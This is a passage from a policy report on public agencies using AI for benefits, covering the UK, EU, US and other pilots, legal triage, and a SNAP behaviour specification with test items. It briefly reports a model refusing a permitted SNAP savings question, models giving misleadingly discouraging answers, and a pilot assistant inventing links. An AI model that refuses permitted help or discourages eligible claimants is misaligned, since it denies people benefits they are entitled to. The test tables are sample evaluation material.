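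After the launch, staff checked the results every day and adjusted the thresholds. The department has also kept its older routines for handling letters, so a letter the scanner misses should be handled as well as before, unless staff start to assume that the list includes everyone in danger. The Independent reported that DWP did not tell claimants about the scanning. Its record is now public, but few people who write to the department are likely to have seen it.

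The department uses another model on claims for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. It matches the health condition a claimant writes on the form to an official list. Helen Wylie, who leads DWP's digital work, told a House of Commons committee in the second half of 2025 that the model had raised the match rate from the low 30s to more than 80 percent. The rate measures how often the software found an entry on the list, whether or not the entry was correct.

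### Tools for staff

From October 2024 to March 2025, DWP gave 3,549 staff the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They used it mainly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for information. DWP (2026) estimates that they saved an average of 19 minutes a day on eight routine tasks. It compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 staff who had no licence, and adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. GDS had reported a saving of 26 minutes a day from an earlier trial with 20,000 civil servants, but that trial had no comparison group.

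The 19-minute estimate is shaky. Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, nobody measured their work before the trial, and they estimated their own time savings. The figure is also hard to reconcile with DWP's estimates for individual tasks, which are 26 minutes a day saved on searching for information and 25 on emails. Unless Copilot slowed people down on other tasks, 19 minutes must be an average per task. Eight tasks would then save about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

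The trial also covered only central office staff, not jobcentre staff. It is therefore weak evidence about claims work, where saving 19 minutes would not justify more wrongful denials. In April 2025 the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, which cannot draw on DWP's own data and which the evaluation did not cover.

Two DWP prototypes supported work that affects claimants more directly. A-cubed gave work coaches, who help jobseekers, quick access to advice on how to move someone towards employment. Aigent summarised the evidence in claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, so that staff could include it in decision letters. DWP's annual report presented both as successful tests of generative AI. The department later abandoned both, along with four other prototypes, according to Tech Monitor, which cites documents The Guardian obtained through freedom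 of information requests. The problems included reliability, testing and making the tools work on a large scale.

A successful "proof of concept" usually means that a tool worked on selected examples with its developers there to help. The Los Angeles chatbot for caseworkers and the drafting tools in Colorado and Nevada, covered in later sections, offer better evidence on this kind of work.

### Automated decisions

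DWP already automates some decisions. In February 2026, the minister Western said in a written answer to Parliament that the department tells people when software may have made a decision in their case and how to ask for a human review (*Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In an earlier answer, Western stated that DWP does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment (*Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

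Both statements can be true, because much of the automation consists of ordinary programs. Schofield told the Commons committee that the department receives monthly earnings data from the tax authority and uses it to calculate Universal Credit automatically. He also said that people make 85 percent of new state pension claims online and that software can handle the vast majority of those from start to finish. Robodebt showed how much harm a simple program can do, so an agency should test these systems as carefully as it would test a language model.

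The minister's assurance also does not rule out AI influencing the official who makes the decision. For instance, DWP uses machine learning to score some claims for fraud risk, which raises questions of unequal treatment covered later.

### Other countries

Ukraine has gone further than Britain in letting a chatbot act for people. Its government app, Diia, has a test version of an assistant that carries out some services within the chat. Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister at the time, called it the world's first national AI agent to do so, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. An assistant that files benefits forms creates a risk beyond giving bad answers, because it could misunderstand an instruction and submit a false statement in the claimant's name.

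The team behind Govt.nz, the New Zealand government's main website, piloted an assistant that answered from a selection of official sites. The team compared seven models and then tested two, Google's Gemini and Claude Sonnet, at length. Eighty-five percent of participants found the assistant more efficient than their previous way of looking for government information. But it sometimes tried to fill in forms or work out whether people met eligibility criteria, which confused users and duplicated tools that agencies already had. The team concluded that the assistant should send people to those tools.

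The assistant also made up links, gave wrong answers with too much confidence and used outdated pages when better ones were available, because it had no instructions on which sources to prefer. When tested with violent or aggressive messages, some models encouraged harmful actions. As a useful side effect, the pilot exposed duplicate and contradictory pages across government.

The team reports that better instructions improved the models' performance by 77 to 115 percent, but gives no starting score. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, a score that rose by 115 percent must have started below 47, and one that rose by 77 percent below 57. The early versions would therefore have been poor, and the percentages do not show whether the later ones were good.

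Singapore began testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), the agencies responsible stressed that it does not replace helplines or public-facing officers. In the United States, several states already had chatbots when the federal government launched America.gov in September. America.gov was built with Google and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) reports that the chatbot answers questions about benefits and eligibility but cannot yet file applications.

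### What the operators have not published

GDS gives a single accuracy figure for all topics, although benefits are among the subjects people ask about most. That figure could hide poor accuracy on benefits. If a tenth of the questions concerned benefits and the chatbot got only 60 percent of them right, it could still reach 90 percent overall by getting just over 93 percent of the rest right. The figure also combines different kinds of mistake. Wrongly telling an eligible person that they do not qualify may cost them months of income, while the opposite mistake usually leads to a wasted application. GDS stores questions and answers for 12 months, so it has the data to count these mistakes separately. It has not released its test questions, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

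DWP names the right measures for its letter scanner, precision and recall, but gives no results. Precision is the share of flagged letters that come from people who need help, and recall is the share of people who need help whom the scanner finds. Recall matters more here, and measuring it requires staff to read a random sample of the letters the scanner did not flag.

Results by group are also missing. GDS has not reported whether GOV.UK Chat is less accurate for people who write in poor English or describe a disability in everyday words. DWP carried out an equality analysis of its scanner but left the findings out of the public record. DWP states in that record that the data contained no protected characteristics, such as disability, or proxies for them. That is hard to reconcile with the scanner's use in looking for signs of mental illness. Removing names also leaves spelling, handwriting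 and phrasing in place, which can all affect how well a model reads a letter.

None of these operators has published what happened to people afterwards, such as whether they claimed, what they received or whether they won an appeal. The official records include a question about appeals. DSIT answers that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists with decisions, and DWP answers that the question does not apply to the letter scanner. But a person who reads a wrong answer and never claims has no decision to appeal. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers and warns that they remain responsible for following the tax rules. An operator could learn more by asking a sample of users, a few months later, whether they claimed and what the agency decided.

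## Deciding which tasks a model may be given

Before an agency chooses a model or a supplier, it should decide whether a model may do the task. Written answers to the five questions below let a colleague or auditor check that decision. The legal question comes last because its answer depends on what the system is for and how its output affects people.

1. What is the task? Describe it as a single action with an input, an output and a user, such as "reads a letter and puts it in one of twelve queues for staff". "Helps with correspondence" is too vague to judge. Software that does several things needs an entry for each. The entry should include what staff will probably do with the output on a busy day, whatever the manual tells them to do.
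2. Whom would an error harm? Take each kind of error separately, since a chatbot that wrongly discourages a claimant does far more harm than one that wrongly encourages an application.
3. Can the agency undo the harm? It can pay arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction. Some losses only look reversible. SNAP benefits run from the day a household files, so a household that files three months late because of bad advice has normally lost three months of food money.
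4. Would anyone notice? Name the person who would see the mistake, and what they would compare the output with. A caseworker who has the original letter open and time to read it can catch a bad summary. A caseworker who sees only the summary can't.
5. Which law applies, and does it forbid the task, attach conditions or leave it alone? Where lawyers disagree, record both readings, then either plan for the stricter one or narrow the task until they agree.

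An agency may give a model a task if the model's errors would do little harm, or if a named person will catch them in time to correct them. If an error could do serious harm that nobody would notice or could undo, the agency should withhold the task from the model or change it. Wisconsin's pandemic system, which could pay unemployment claims but not refuse them, fits this rule because its mistakes lost public money but did not leave claimants unable to pay their rent.

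### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including accuracy requirements and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(a) covers systems intended for use by public authorities, or companies acting for them, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system's intended use is the one its provider states, and an agency that develops its own system and puts it into service is the provider.

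A listed system can escape the high-risk class if it does not materially influence decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a copy of the legal text, the provider may claim this exception for a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
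- prepares for an assessment

The exception is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or behaviour. A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), officials apply these rules to examples from benefits work.

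| Task | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether to award unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flagging applications so that staff can check them for fraud | High-risk |
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Summarising medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Looking up facts for a case handler, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
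| Translating an application | Exempt |
| Suggesting which office should assess an application | Outside point 5(a) |

The Commission published the draft in May 2026 without a timetable for adopting it. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the Act.

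In its draft, the Commission considers that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A tool that recommends awards stays high-risk however carefully officials check it, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow. The Commission also does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. It treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so an agency can't avoid the duties by splitting a tool into parts that look harmless.

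The exemption for summaries is the weakest part of the draft. It depends on the case handler reviewing the relevant information in the reports, which leaves little time saved. If the case handler relies on the summary instead, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, and the claimant could lose the award because the model left out a diagnosis. An agency that is entitled to the exemption but has a bad answer to question 4 should still test the tool as if it were high-risk.

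A public body must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists six things the assessment must describe: how the agency will use the system, how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency then notifies the national authority that enforces the Act. Answers to the first four triage questions supply much of this information. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so an authority may assess a system more strictly than the Act requires, or decide not to use it, and that the provider can't challenge that choice under the EU's internal market or fundamental rights rules.

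The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets an agency rely on its data protection impact assessment where the two assessments overlap.

Systems that public authorities already use by December 2027 have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. Lawyers could disagree over whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Suppliers often retire models within a couple of years, so this question will arise for most chatbots before 2030. An agency that hurries to launch before December 2027 may therefore gain less time than it expects. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency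 duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine, have applied since August 2026.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing or cutting a benefit clearly has such effects. An agency may still automate the decision if a law authorises this and protects the claimant's rights. The other exceptions, for explicit consent and contracts, rarely suit benefits, since a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

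Human review counts for more under Article 22 of the GDPR than under the AI Act, because Article 22 does not cover decisions that a person really makes. In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this exception in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it just supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got a full explanation from anyone, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

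The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. If officials refuse nearly every claim that a model marks as doubtful, the mark itself is arguably the decision, even if an official signs the letter. The Court set no percentage, but in the SCHUFA case a low score led to refusal almost every time. An agency should log how often its officials depart from the model's output. If they almost never do, the model may be good, but it is harder to claim that a person made the decisions.

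### The UK's rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. The old Article 22 largely prohibited such decisions when they had significant effects, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since February 5, 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, called this a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The old rule still applies to decisions taken before February 5.

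An agency may now take a significant decision without meaningful human involvement if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. If the decision rests even partly on "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity, the agency also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract.

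That rule covers much of the benefits system, since officials can hardly decide a disability claim without health data. The Social Security Act 1998 lets DWP make benefit decisions by computer, which should meet the requirement that the law authorises them. The department would still have to show a substantial public interest. A model that decides housing costs could therefore face different rules from one that decides disability payments in the same office.

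Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The Act requires agencies to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers define the term further by regulation. The ICO gave its reading in a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and consulted on it in the spring, but on November 13 it still described its guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. In the meantime, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, sets a sensible standard. It says review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture, so an official who clears a recommendation every twenty seconds falls short.

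### Merit staff in the United States

The main American limit is the merit staffing rule, which allows only civil servants to certify a SNAP household, so a model may not make the determination. The rule is much less clear about how far a model may influence that decision, for instance by drafting the reasons or recommending a result. Ho and colleagues found that federal regulations require merit staff to make determinations and also require states to outsource technology, but do not settle what happens when the technology makes part of the determination.

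Deadlines make this worse. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal volume, and for much of 2020 more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits. States had to choose between breaking the timeliness rules and risking a breach of the staffing rules.

The boundary between general guidance and advice on a person's own claim is no firmer, because it rests on convention. One lawyer could argue that a chatbot may do whatever USDA lets contractors do, including screening callers for eligibility. Another could reply that USDA's approval for call centers does not cover software, because it was given for people whom a supervisor can question.

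Ho and colleagues propose a different test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that deciding what procedure is due requires considering the risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. They infer that an agency must measure that risk for both its staff and its software, and that adopting AI without doing so is probably "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which US courts overturn agency decisions. This is a scholarly argument, not settled law, but a state that has measured its error rates will be easier to defend however courts rule.

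USDA tried to clarify matters in April 2024 with a framework for states that use AI in its benefit programs. President Biden had called for such guidance in an executive order, including guidance on keeping automation consistent with merit staffing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which did not by itself withdraw the framework but removed the instruction behind it. Before citing the framework in a contract or a defense, a state should get a written answer from USDA on whether it still applies. The state must follow the merit staffing rule either way.

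### A chatbot that answers "do I qualify?"

Suppose a chatbot asks for a person's age, income and household size and then tells them whether they qualify for a benefit. Its worst error is telling an eligible person that they don't qualify. At the 2024 SNAP average of about $187 a person each month, a family of three that puts off applying for six months because of this error loses nearly $3,400. The family normally can't recover the money, and the agency won't notice the error because no case file exists. These harms are enough for the task to fail the triage before legal review.

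Lawyers in the EU could disagree about whether a chatbot that judges if a person's circumstances meet the conditions for a benefit is high-risk. It arguably is, because that is what evaluating eligibility ordinarily means. In the Commission's draft, a system used solely to evaluate eligibility is high-risk even if nobody uses its output to grant or refuse anything. The draft also names false findings of ineligibility among the harms the high-risk entry is meant to prevent.

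The case against relies on the draft's description of evaluation as something an authority generally does before granting or denying a benefit. The chatbot's answer never enters that process, and the person can still apply. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, gives a close analogy from lending. A tool that helps people fill in a credit application and tells them how their answers may affect their chance of approval is not high-risk if the lender does not use it in the assessment.

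The analogy is imperfect because a discouraged claimant can't try another welfare office the way a borrower can try another bank. An agency would do better to treat giving a claimant a personal verdict as a high-risk use. The exception for preparatory tasks is unlikely to apply, since the Commission denies it to systems that evaluate a specific case.

Article 22 is harder to apply here. In the SCHUFA case, a lender relied on the score to make a decision about someone else. Here, claimants rely on the answer to make their own decisions, so an agency could reasonably say that it has taken no decision. A claimant's lawyer would reply that the Court read "decision" broadly to avoid leaving people unprotected, and that the effect on the family's income is the same. The agency probably has the stronger argument, in Britain as well as in the EU, though neither side could be sure of winning.

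The agency can avoid most of the dispute by changing the task. The chatbot could explain the conditions in general terms, never tell anyone that they don't qualify, and always say how to apply and whom to call. That version probably falls outside point 5(a) and on the permitted side of the American line between guidance and advice. It will bring in more applications from people who turn out to be ineligible. An office that already misses its deadlines needs to plan for processing these, or they will delay everyone else.

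### A tool that ranks letters by urgency

DWP's letter scanner flags letters whose writers may need urgent help. Suppose an agency goes further and has a model rank all its post by urgency, so that staff read the top-ranked letters first. The model might rank a letter too low because, for example, the writer describes an eviction in a calm tone. Staff would not see the mistake until they reached the letter, when it may be too late to help.

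If a model ranks letters by urgency, staff may never reach the ones at the bottom. Suppose 25,000 letters arrive each day and staff can read 20,000. The backlog grows by 5,000 a day and reaches 100,000 after 20 days. If staff had read the letters in order of arrival, each new letter would now wait about five days. With strict ranking, staff answer urgent letters the same day but never answer the lowest-ranked fifth.

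An agency's lawyer could say that the AI Act's entry for benefits, point 5(a), does not cover a model that ranks letters, since the model neither evaluates eligibility nor grants anything. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. The other side would point out that the Commission lists being put in a lower-priority category among the harms behind point 5(a), and classes as high-risk a tool that prioritises home care among people already eligible. But that tool also determines how many hours of care each person gets, whereas ranking letters affects only how long people wait.

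Whether a model that ranks letters is high-risk depends on whether point 5(a) applies, because the exception would not be available. The Commission does not consider ranking a narrow procedural task, and a model that infers from a letter that its writer is suicidal or destitute is probably profiling. Sorting letters by subject, such as changes of address, is much safer legally. If the same software ranks letters and sorts them by subject, and staff use the results together, the Commission's rule on linked components could make all of it high-risk.

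Staff who work strictly down the list draw strongly on it for the purposes of Article 22. A place in the queue may affect a person as much as a refusal does, depending on how long the wait is and what the letter asks for. Under British law, even a tool that only flags letters raises a difficulty, because a person reads each flagged letter but nobody reviews whether the others should have been flagged. If an unflagged letter asks for an emergency payment and waits for weeks, its writer could argue that the software alone took a significant decision, based partly on health data. The agency's best answer is that it handles unflagged letters as quickly as it did before it used the software, which is true only while it keeps enough staff on the ordinary post.

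In the United States, ranking cases is not an eligibility determination, so merit staffing rules probably do not prevent a model from doing it. SNAP's seven-day deadline for paying urgent cases still applies, even when the model ranks a case low.

The agency can make the tool acceptable by setting a maximum wait for every letter, whatever its rank, and by having staff read a random sample from the bottom of the list each day. The sample lets the agency answer question 4. The maximum wait limits the delay from a wrong ranking to days, provided the agency has enough readers to meet it.

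## Writing down what the system should do

Once an agency decides that a model may do a task, its staff need to write a behaviour specification, a versioned statement of what the system must do, may do and must not do, in terms that staff can test. The model's standing instructions can't serve as the specification, because lawyers and caseworkers have to be able to read it and programmers reword those instructions whenever they change the model. Without a specification, nobody can settle whether a bad reply was a fault or was what the agency intended.

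A person who lost their job two months ago, has no income and has $10,000 in the bank asks whether they can get food stamps. Their question shows how much the document has to cover.

### The same savings in Texas and California

The question comes from Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a series of posts from early 2025 on testing what models know about SNAP. Propel makes a phone app that more than five million people use each month to check their SNAP balance. Dave Guarino, who wrote the series, published 25 sample test items, two of which ask about the $10,000 and differ only in the state. The right answer is no in Texas and yes in California.

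The federal asset limit from October 1 is $3,000, or $4,750 if someone in the household is disabled or at least 60 (USDA, *SNAP*, 2026). But a state may treat households as having passed the asset test if they qualify for some minor service paid for with cash-welfare funds, and in many states that service is a brochure. USDA's state-by-state chart of this option, *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (June 2026), lists no asset limit for California and a $5,000 limit for Texas, which also counts any value above $22,000 in a household's car.

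Both of Propel's answers still hold, but some of the rules have changed. Alaska was among the 13 states with asset limits that Propel listed in 2025, but the June chart shows no limit there. Indiana gave up the option in July 2026, which should lower its limit from $5,000 to the federal $3,000. On November 10 USDA proposed to end the option for households that receive only minor services. The proposal is not in force, and USDA is taking comments until December 10 (Paluzzi 2026, *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP*). If USDA adopts it, a Californian with $10,000 will normally be over the limit. The government estimates that more than six million people would lose SNAP, according to *Trump Administration Rule Would Take SNAP Away From Millions More Working Families*, a statement by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities opposing the change.

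SNAP's three-month time limit has already changed the answer for California. Since June 1, 2026, it has covered adults there aged 18 to 64 who don't work, study or train and aren't exempt. The Western Center on Law & Poverty's *Time Limits on CalFresh* (2026) tells claimants that the county must check at the interview whether the limit applies (CalFresh is California's name for SNAP). So the full answer is now "yes, but perhaps only for three months". Propel's test would pass a reply that said yes without mentioning the time limit.

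### A literal answer, a refusal and a good answer

In August and September 2025 Guarino asked 44 models a shorter version of the question that didn't name a state, and he describes the results in Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, replied that the savings "may make you ineligible for SNAP, as there are asset limits". This is accurate, but a reader would reasonably conclude that applying was a waste of time, which was wrong for most people in 37 states and Washington, DC. A single person with no income now gets the maximum of $306 a month, so going without it for three months costs $918.

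A refusal is easier for an agency to defend, because the system can truthfully say that eligibility depends on facts the person hasn't given and that only civil servants may determine it. In Propel's spring 2025 test, OpenAI's o1 refused the Texas question. But Propel points out that a refusal sends many SNAP claimants to a phone line where they may wait an hour, and some will hang up. The merit staffing rule doesn't require the refusal, since it restricts who may determine a claim, not who may explain a savings limit.

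Newer models do much better. GPT-5's answer began "Most states don't care about your savings", and several models listed the 13 states that did count savings. They answered from memory, though, so a model that still repeats that list would wrongly discourage people in Alaska from applying.

Here is a good reply for California, in plain words:

> You may well be able to get food help. In California, most people's savings don't count. You can start an application today with just your name, address and signature. Some adults can get help for only three months unless they work, study or have a good reason not to. Your county will check this at your interview.

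For Texas:

> Texas has a savings limit of $5,000 for most households, so $10,000 is over the limit. If your savings drop to $5,000, you could qualify. You can apply at any time, and the state office will decide.

The Texas reply differs from Propel's one-word answer because someone with no income is living on those savings. If rent and bills come to $1,500 a month, their savings will fall to the limit in less than four months. "No" is correct today, but someone who hears only that may not ask again. The reply also gives no verdict on the person's claim. An agency that wants to stay further from personal advice could state the limit and let the person compare their savings with it.

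### How far usefulness should go

Propel argues that strict accuracy has to be balanced against information that helps people get through the process. An agency official could object that hopeful answers bring in applications from people who don't qualify, which slows down everyone else's, and that a household must repay an overpayment even when it followed bad advice. Guarino accepts that standards depend on the purpose. He tolerates more refusals in a general test of models than in his own product, and notes that an agency and a legal aid lawyer may want different answers to the same question, since the lawyer works for one client.

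Much of this dispute goes away if accuracy is judged by what an ordinary reader will conclude as well as by the literal wording. By that standard, GPT-3.5's answer was inaccurate. A conflict remains where the system can be useful only by guessing. In those cases, the specification's author should consider which mistake does more harm. When someone asks whether to apply, the more harmful mistake is wrongly discouraging them.

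The balance is different when someone asks about a duty. In one item in Propel's set, a person on SNAP has just got a job and asks when to report the income. GPT-4o mini chose "immediately", Anthropic's Sonnet models chose "after the first paycheck", and the right choice was "it depends". In California, a person whose notice gives "N/A" as their income reporting threshold need not report until the next scheduled form. If the system assumes this applies to everyone, people who have to report sooner will run up debts. It should ask which state the person lives in and what their notice says. If they don't know, it should tell them to check with the office before relying on the later date.

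General models are not reliable enough for an agency to leave these choices to them. In June 2026, the best one on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) answered 71.7 percent of SNAP questions correctly.

### Ranking and dating the sources

The system needs to know which source wins when two disagree. For a US state agency, the usual order is:

1. federal statutes and regulations
2. state laws and regulations
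3. the state policy manual, as amended by later directives
4. web pages, leaflets and answers to common questions
5. the habits of a particular office

Local habits can settle which form to use or which number to call, but never whether somebody is entitled.

The order settles conflicts but doesn't determine where to look first. USDA's memo on the 2027 amounts is the obvious place to find the current asset limit, even though each page carries a notice that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute or contract gives it that force.

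The federal regulation sets a limit of $3,000 but lets states choose otherwise, so it doesn't conflict with California's manual, which has no limit. Applying the ranking mechanically would wrongly impose the federal limit there. For each rule, the specification should therefore record whether a higher source allows a lower one to vary it. A search program that fetches both passages won't reliably detect this permission, and some models won't either. Guarino suspects that a model given both the federal rules and the state manual might make more mistakes than one given only the manual. He suggests testing this, which any agency could do with 100 questions.

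The problem will come up in any tool that draws on several layers of policy. One example is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which Anthropic and the non-profit Code for America are building for caseworkers. Government Executive (2026) reported that it uses federal regulations, state manual sections and policy directives.

When the manual actually contradicts the law, the model should not choose between them. The system should show staff both passages and report the conflict to the person responsible for the policy. It should tell claimants that the office will decide and that they can apply now. An agency that ranks its manual above the law would automate any unlawful instruction in the manual, as Robodebt did.

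Every document also needs a start date and, once something replaces it, an end date. SNAP amounts change each October, and even specialists sometimes get them wrong. The first post in Propel's series, from February 2025, gives asset limits of $2,750 and $4,250, while its September 2025 article gives $3,000 and $4,500. Both dates are in the same federal fiscal year, so the earlier figures were almost certainly out of date. Tests also go out of date. One of Propel's test items checks for $292 as the maximum benefit for one person, so it would now fail a system that correctly answered $306.

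Eligibility rules can depend on both county and date. The California Department of Social Services' *CalFresh Work and Community Engagement Requirements* lists seven counties where the three-month limit does not apply from November 1, 2026 to October 31, 2027. Alpine County's exemption ended the day before that list took effect.

The system should use the rule that applied during the period in question. A person appealing a refusal from September 2026 needs the limits from that month, so the agency has to keep old versions of its rules. The agency should also label proposed changes clearly. Otherwise the system may retrieve a page about USDA's November plan and tell a Californian that the savings rule has ended.

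### What applicants look for before they trust an answer

In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people whom a SNAP office had turned down at least once. The participants read a sample rejection letter, then questioned a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual.

Several participants wanted a way to check the answers. One asked that the system "tell where in the regulations it is", and also said that an AI whose information stopped in 2022 would be useless because the rules keep changing. Some trusted a .gov address, while another participant felt more comfortable with a tool from a university or a local food bank than one from the government. These wishes can become requirements that each reply link to the passage it relies on, give the date someone last checked that passage, and make clear who runs the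 service.

Five of the ten, however, accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them. A citation does not help someone who never opens it, so the reply has to leave the right impression on its own. The specification should require the reply to include the most important exception, even if the linked page also covers it.

Participants also confused the chatbot, which only gave information, with a system that decides cases, and one feared that an AI would be more likely to deny people. A short statement at the start can help: "This chat can't see your case and doesn't decide it." One participant would have been suspicious if the chatbot had asked for a case number, though they regularly emailed such details to caseworkers. The system should ask for personal details only when it needs them, and say why.

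The policy manager and the charity director who advised the researchers wanted answers at a fifth-grade reading level (about age ten) that kept all necessary detail. Propel tests for a sixth-grade level, and its grading model marked down an answer for words such as "procedures" and "correspondence". The interviews are weak evidence on reading level because Jo and colleagues recruited through a Reddit forum, and nine of their ten participants had a university degree. An agency should test its replies with claimants who find official letters hard to read.

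The specification also has to name the languages the agency has checked. Guarino reports in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that in spring 2025 a user of Propel's chat tool began writing in Haitian Creole and the model replied in the same language, which nobody had planned for. This was probably better than replying in English, but a fluent reply in an untested language may misstate a rule. In such languages the system could answer, say that the agency hasn't checked its translations, and offer an interpreter.

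### When to ask, answer or hand over

A system should ask a question before replying only if the user's answer could change the reply. For the person with $10,000, the state matters most. In Nebraska, they are under the $25,000 limit. In Texas, they are already over the limit, so their car makes no difference, though it would matter to someone with $4,000 in the bank and a $24,000 car. In California, the system can answer first and then ask about age, health and children, because those affect how long the help lasts. San Diego County's *CalFresh Work Requirement Changes (HR 1)* lists the exemptions, which include pregnancy, caring for a child under 14 and being unfit for work.

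People don't always ask the question that would help them most. Someone whose benefits stop may ask how to reapply. Reapplying starts a new 30-day wait, while sending in a late form or a missing payslip might restore the payments much sooner. Propel's tool therefore helped about 1,000 people work out why a payment hadn't arrived, and passed those it couldn't help to staff, who contacted them directly. Guarino reports that benefits returned modestly sooner than in a control group, but gives no figures.

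The specification should be equally careful about what happens when the system can't answer. The system should say what it can't answer, explain what the person can safely do in the meantime, which is often to apply, and give a phone number that somebody answers. "Contact your local office" is a poor handover because it does none of this. With the person's permission, the system should also pass on the conversation so that they don't have to repeat it. The manager of the receiving team should agree to the expected volume before handovers begin.

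Urgent need overrides all of this. If someone says they have no food, the system should stop asking questions and first give a phone number and SNAP's seven-day route for urgent cases. It shouldn't promise that the person will qualify for it.

### The finished clause and its tests

The table gives a template for a clause and fills it in for the savings question. A state agency would need only its own state's rule, while a national service would need every state's.

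| Field | What to write | Savings and SNAP, public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Users, topics and places, and what the clause leaves out | Anyone asking whether savings affect SNAP. Not lottery winnings or an open case |
| Rule and sources | The rule, its sources in rank order, and any choice left to a lower source | States may drop the federal asset limit: 7 CFR 273.2(j)(2), then the state manual. Amounts: USDA's memo of August 21, 2026 |
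| Dates | Start, next check, and events that force an earlier check | From October 1, 2026. Check monthly against USDA's chart, and at once if USDA adopts its November proposal |
| Ask first | Questions that could change the reply | The state. In Texas, the car's value if savings are under $5,000 |
| Must say | Points that every reply needs | The state's rule before any federal figure, and how to apply. In California, the three-month limit |
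| Must not say | Statements that would do harm | That the person does not qualify, or that a proposal is in force |
| Citation | What to link to | The state's own page, with the date of the last check |
| Abstention and handover | When to stop, and who takes over | If the check is overdue, say so, invite the person to apply and give the state's number |
| Urgent need | What overrides the rest | No food: phone number and seven-day route first |
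| Language | Reading level and tested languages | Fifth grade, in English and Spanish. Otherwise offer an interpreter |
| Signatures | Names, dates and what each person checked | Policy head, lawyer, call center manager |

Each clause should come with tests, and it helps to write them early. Guarino quotes Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher, who recommends writing the tests first and then finding instructions that pass them. These would do for a start:

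| Question | A passing reply | A failing reply |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, no income, Texas | Gives the $5,000 limit and says the person can apply | Tells them they don't qualify |
| The same, California | Says that savings rarely count and mentions the time limit | Gives the federal limit as if it applied |
| The same, no state given | Asks for the state and says that most states ignore savings | Opens with "there are asset limits" |
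| The same, Nebraska | Gives the $25,000 limit | Treats the person as over the limit |
| "Didn't they end the savings rule in California?" | Explains that USDA has only proposed it | Confirms the rumour |
| $10,000 in a frozen account and no food in the house | Gives urgent help first and hands over | Discusses the asset limit first |

The frozen account matters because the rest of the clause might lead the system to the wrong reply. An author who can't think of such a case should ask a caseworker for one. A later section covers how to grade the replies.

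### The same clause for staff

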